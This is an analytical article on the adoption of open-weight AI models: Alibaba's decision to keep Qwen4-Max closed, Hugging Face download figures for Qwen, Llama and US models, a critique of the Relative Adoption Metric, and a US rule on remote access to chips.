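"Max" is Alibaba's name for its most capable models. Alibaba had not always published its best model before Qwen4-Max, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts that closed model with "earlier Qwen flagships". It had published Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model of its April 2025 release, but had kept the earlier Max models closed. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with downloadable weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Three months later, Alibaba kept the next Max model, Qwen4-Max, closed.

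Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's own products and paid online service. Alibaba redesigned the architecture and reported that the average cost per task on its internal office-work benchmark fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) highlighted coding scores above those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other twelve.

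Keeping these weights closed will hardly affect Qwen's download total, and Qwen would still have the most downloads if Alibaba stopped publishing its largest models altogether. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up about 2,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of four servers with eight H100 chips each. Hugging Face found that models above 100B parameters account for 1% of all-time downloads on the site and models under 1B for 83%.

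The small models matter far more, and Alibaba has promised to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models. It trained most of the Qwen3 models on the outputs of two larger ones, and it can do the same with a flagship it keeps closed. Outsiders lose the chance to use the flagship's weights to train their own smaller models, or to run the flagship on their own servers.

The open models still drew plenty of enthusiasm. On 16 September, Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face after receiving more than 13,000 likes in a month, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). But likes are almost no guide to downloads. Only one model appears in both the site's top 25 by likes and its top 25 by downloads, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads but just 5,156 likes. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) tried out that model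 on a small desktop machine, using a 72.5-gigabyte compressed copy made by Unsloth. Downloads of such copies count towards Unsloth's total. Alibaba had published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format.

The Next Web reports that Alibaba also wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. That would bring it closer to Meta, which has separate terms for the largest companies.

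### Meta's old models

According to Rai, Meta released new open models in the summer of 2026, but no new Llama. They came out only weeks before Hugging Face's August report, so nearly all of Meta's 227 million downloads must have come from older models.

The 23 May lists of popular models include 16 Llama models with a combined 536.7 million downloads. The newest is Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. Three are Llama 2 models from 2023, which still had 51.6 million downloads in total and ranked in the top ten of their size classes.

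Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the best example of how long a model can keep attracting downloads. Its total rose from 133 million in late March to 152.4 million on 23 May, when it was almost two years old. That increase was larger than the number of downloads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got in its first 60 days.

Lambert and Brand say Meta's adoption had "plateaued". That is true of Llama's monthly downloads, but its total was still growing by about 25 million a month in early 2026.

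### The Relative Adoption Metric

Raw downloads make almost any large model look like a failure next to a small one. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of downloads model *m* had *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, *b*, had at that age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. Lambert and Brand calculate the score at seven ages between 7 and 365 days. They compare each model with the tenth-ranked one instead of the average because one extremely popular model can raise the average for small models about tenfold.

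OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads after 180 days. The threshold for models between 100B and 250B parameters at that age was about 1.06 million, so its score was 21.5 ÷ 1.06, or about 20. The table compares it with other models. The thresholds are calculated from the published downloads and scores.

| Model | Days since release | Downloads | Threshold | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 2.7M | 0.21M | 13.1 |
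| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 2.4M | 0.50M | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 6.5M | 0.48M | 13.7 |
| Nemotron Super 120B (Nvidia) | 60 | 5.2M | 0.47M | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 60 | 3.2M | 0.48M | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90 | 10.3M | 0.48M | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 0.65M | 1.10M | 0.6 |

After 30 days, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B had similar numbers of downloads, but gpt-oss-120b's score is almost three times as high because small models usually get far more downloads. The metric thus shows a US success that isn't visible in Qwen's download totals. Among models with about 120B parameters, both American models had clearly more downloads after 60 days than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

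The scores are less reliable than they look. The score for gpt-oss-120b rose from 13.7 to 21.7 between day 60 and day 90, partly because the threshold did not change. Some candidates are too new to have a figure for the later date, so the raw threshold can fall as the age increases. When it does, Lambert and Brand use the earlier value instead. A real tenth-ranked model would have gained some downloads in those 30 days.

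Scores also depend on the edition. In the January 2026 version (Lambert, 2026, *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*), the divisor was the median of the top ten, and gpt-oss-120b scored 40 at 90 days. In the later edition, its score is about half that for nearly the same number of downloads. The divisor changed from the median to tenth place, which should have raised the score, so the models used for comparison must have become much more popular in the meantime.

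Lambert hoped that the metric would show within 30 to 90 days whether a model was going to matter, but it did not predict DeepSeek-V3.2's later downloads. The model scored below 1 at every age up to 90 days, when it had 648,000 downloads, and Lambert and Brand list it among the underperformers. But their own list for 23 May gives it 16 million, the fourth most of any model above 250B. Either people started using it late or automated downloads suddenly increased.

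### US challengers

OpenAI is the only recent US entrant with downloads on the scale of the established families. Its two gpt-oss models had been downloaded 106.1 million times by 23 May 2026, nine months after their release. By that spring they were getting more downloads a month than all of Mistral's published models combined.

The others are well behind Qwen. Between August 2025 and 27 March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million downloads, mostly of its Nemotron models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had 14.8 million with its Olmo models, and IBM had 8.6 million with Granite. Qwen gained 617 million in the six months to the end of February, about eleven times as many as the three had together. Lambert and Brand instead compare the three with Qwen's lifetime total of 942.1 million, which is a less fair comparison because the other figures only start in August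 2025.

Nvidia has the money to keep releasing open models and a reason to do so, since they help sell its chips. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 open models in the first part of 2026. However, according to Hugging Face, most US releases above 100B parameters are built on Chinese models. The ATOM data assign models to countries by the developer's headquarters, so they would count such releases as American.

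Olmo is meant to be reproducible, so Ai2 (2026) publishes the training data, intermediate versions and evaluations along with the weights. This kind of release fits the ATOM Project's argument about research, and neither Qwen nor Llama offers it. In August 2026 Ai2 announced extra capacity from Hugging Face so that even its largest files would download at full speed. This helps people who already want Olmo, but slow downloads are unlikely to be the reason it has a small fraction of Qwen's users.

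On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reports that Ergo solved 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. It is too early to tell from four days of downloads whether developers will adopt Ergo.

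### The US rule on remote access to chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could slow Chinese AI developers. Export controls already restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

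Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same may not be true of Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business.

The rule would affect Qwen's downloads slowly, if at all. It can't withdraw weights already on people's machines, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 still supplied most of Qwen's downloads in early 2026. Small models also need much less computing power to train than a Qwen4-Max, although the large models used to teach them don't. Llama's download history suggests that Alibaba could go a year or more without an important release and keep most of its monthly downloads.

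The Chinese government could affect Qwen's downloads more directly. The Next Web reports that it has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Limits on only the largest models would barely affect Alibaba's download total, but if Alibaba could no longer publish new small models abroad, Qwen's total would grow only because people keep using old models, as Llama's has since 2024.
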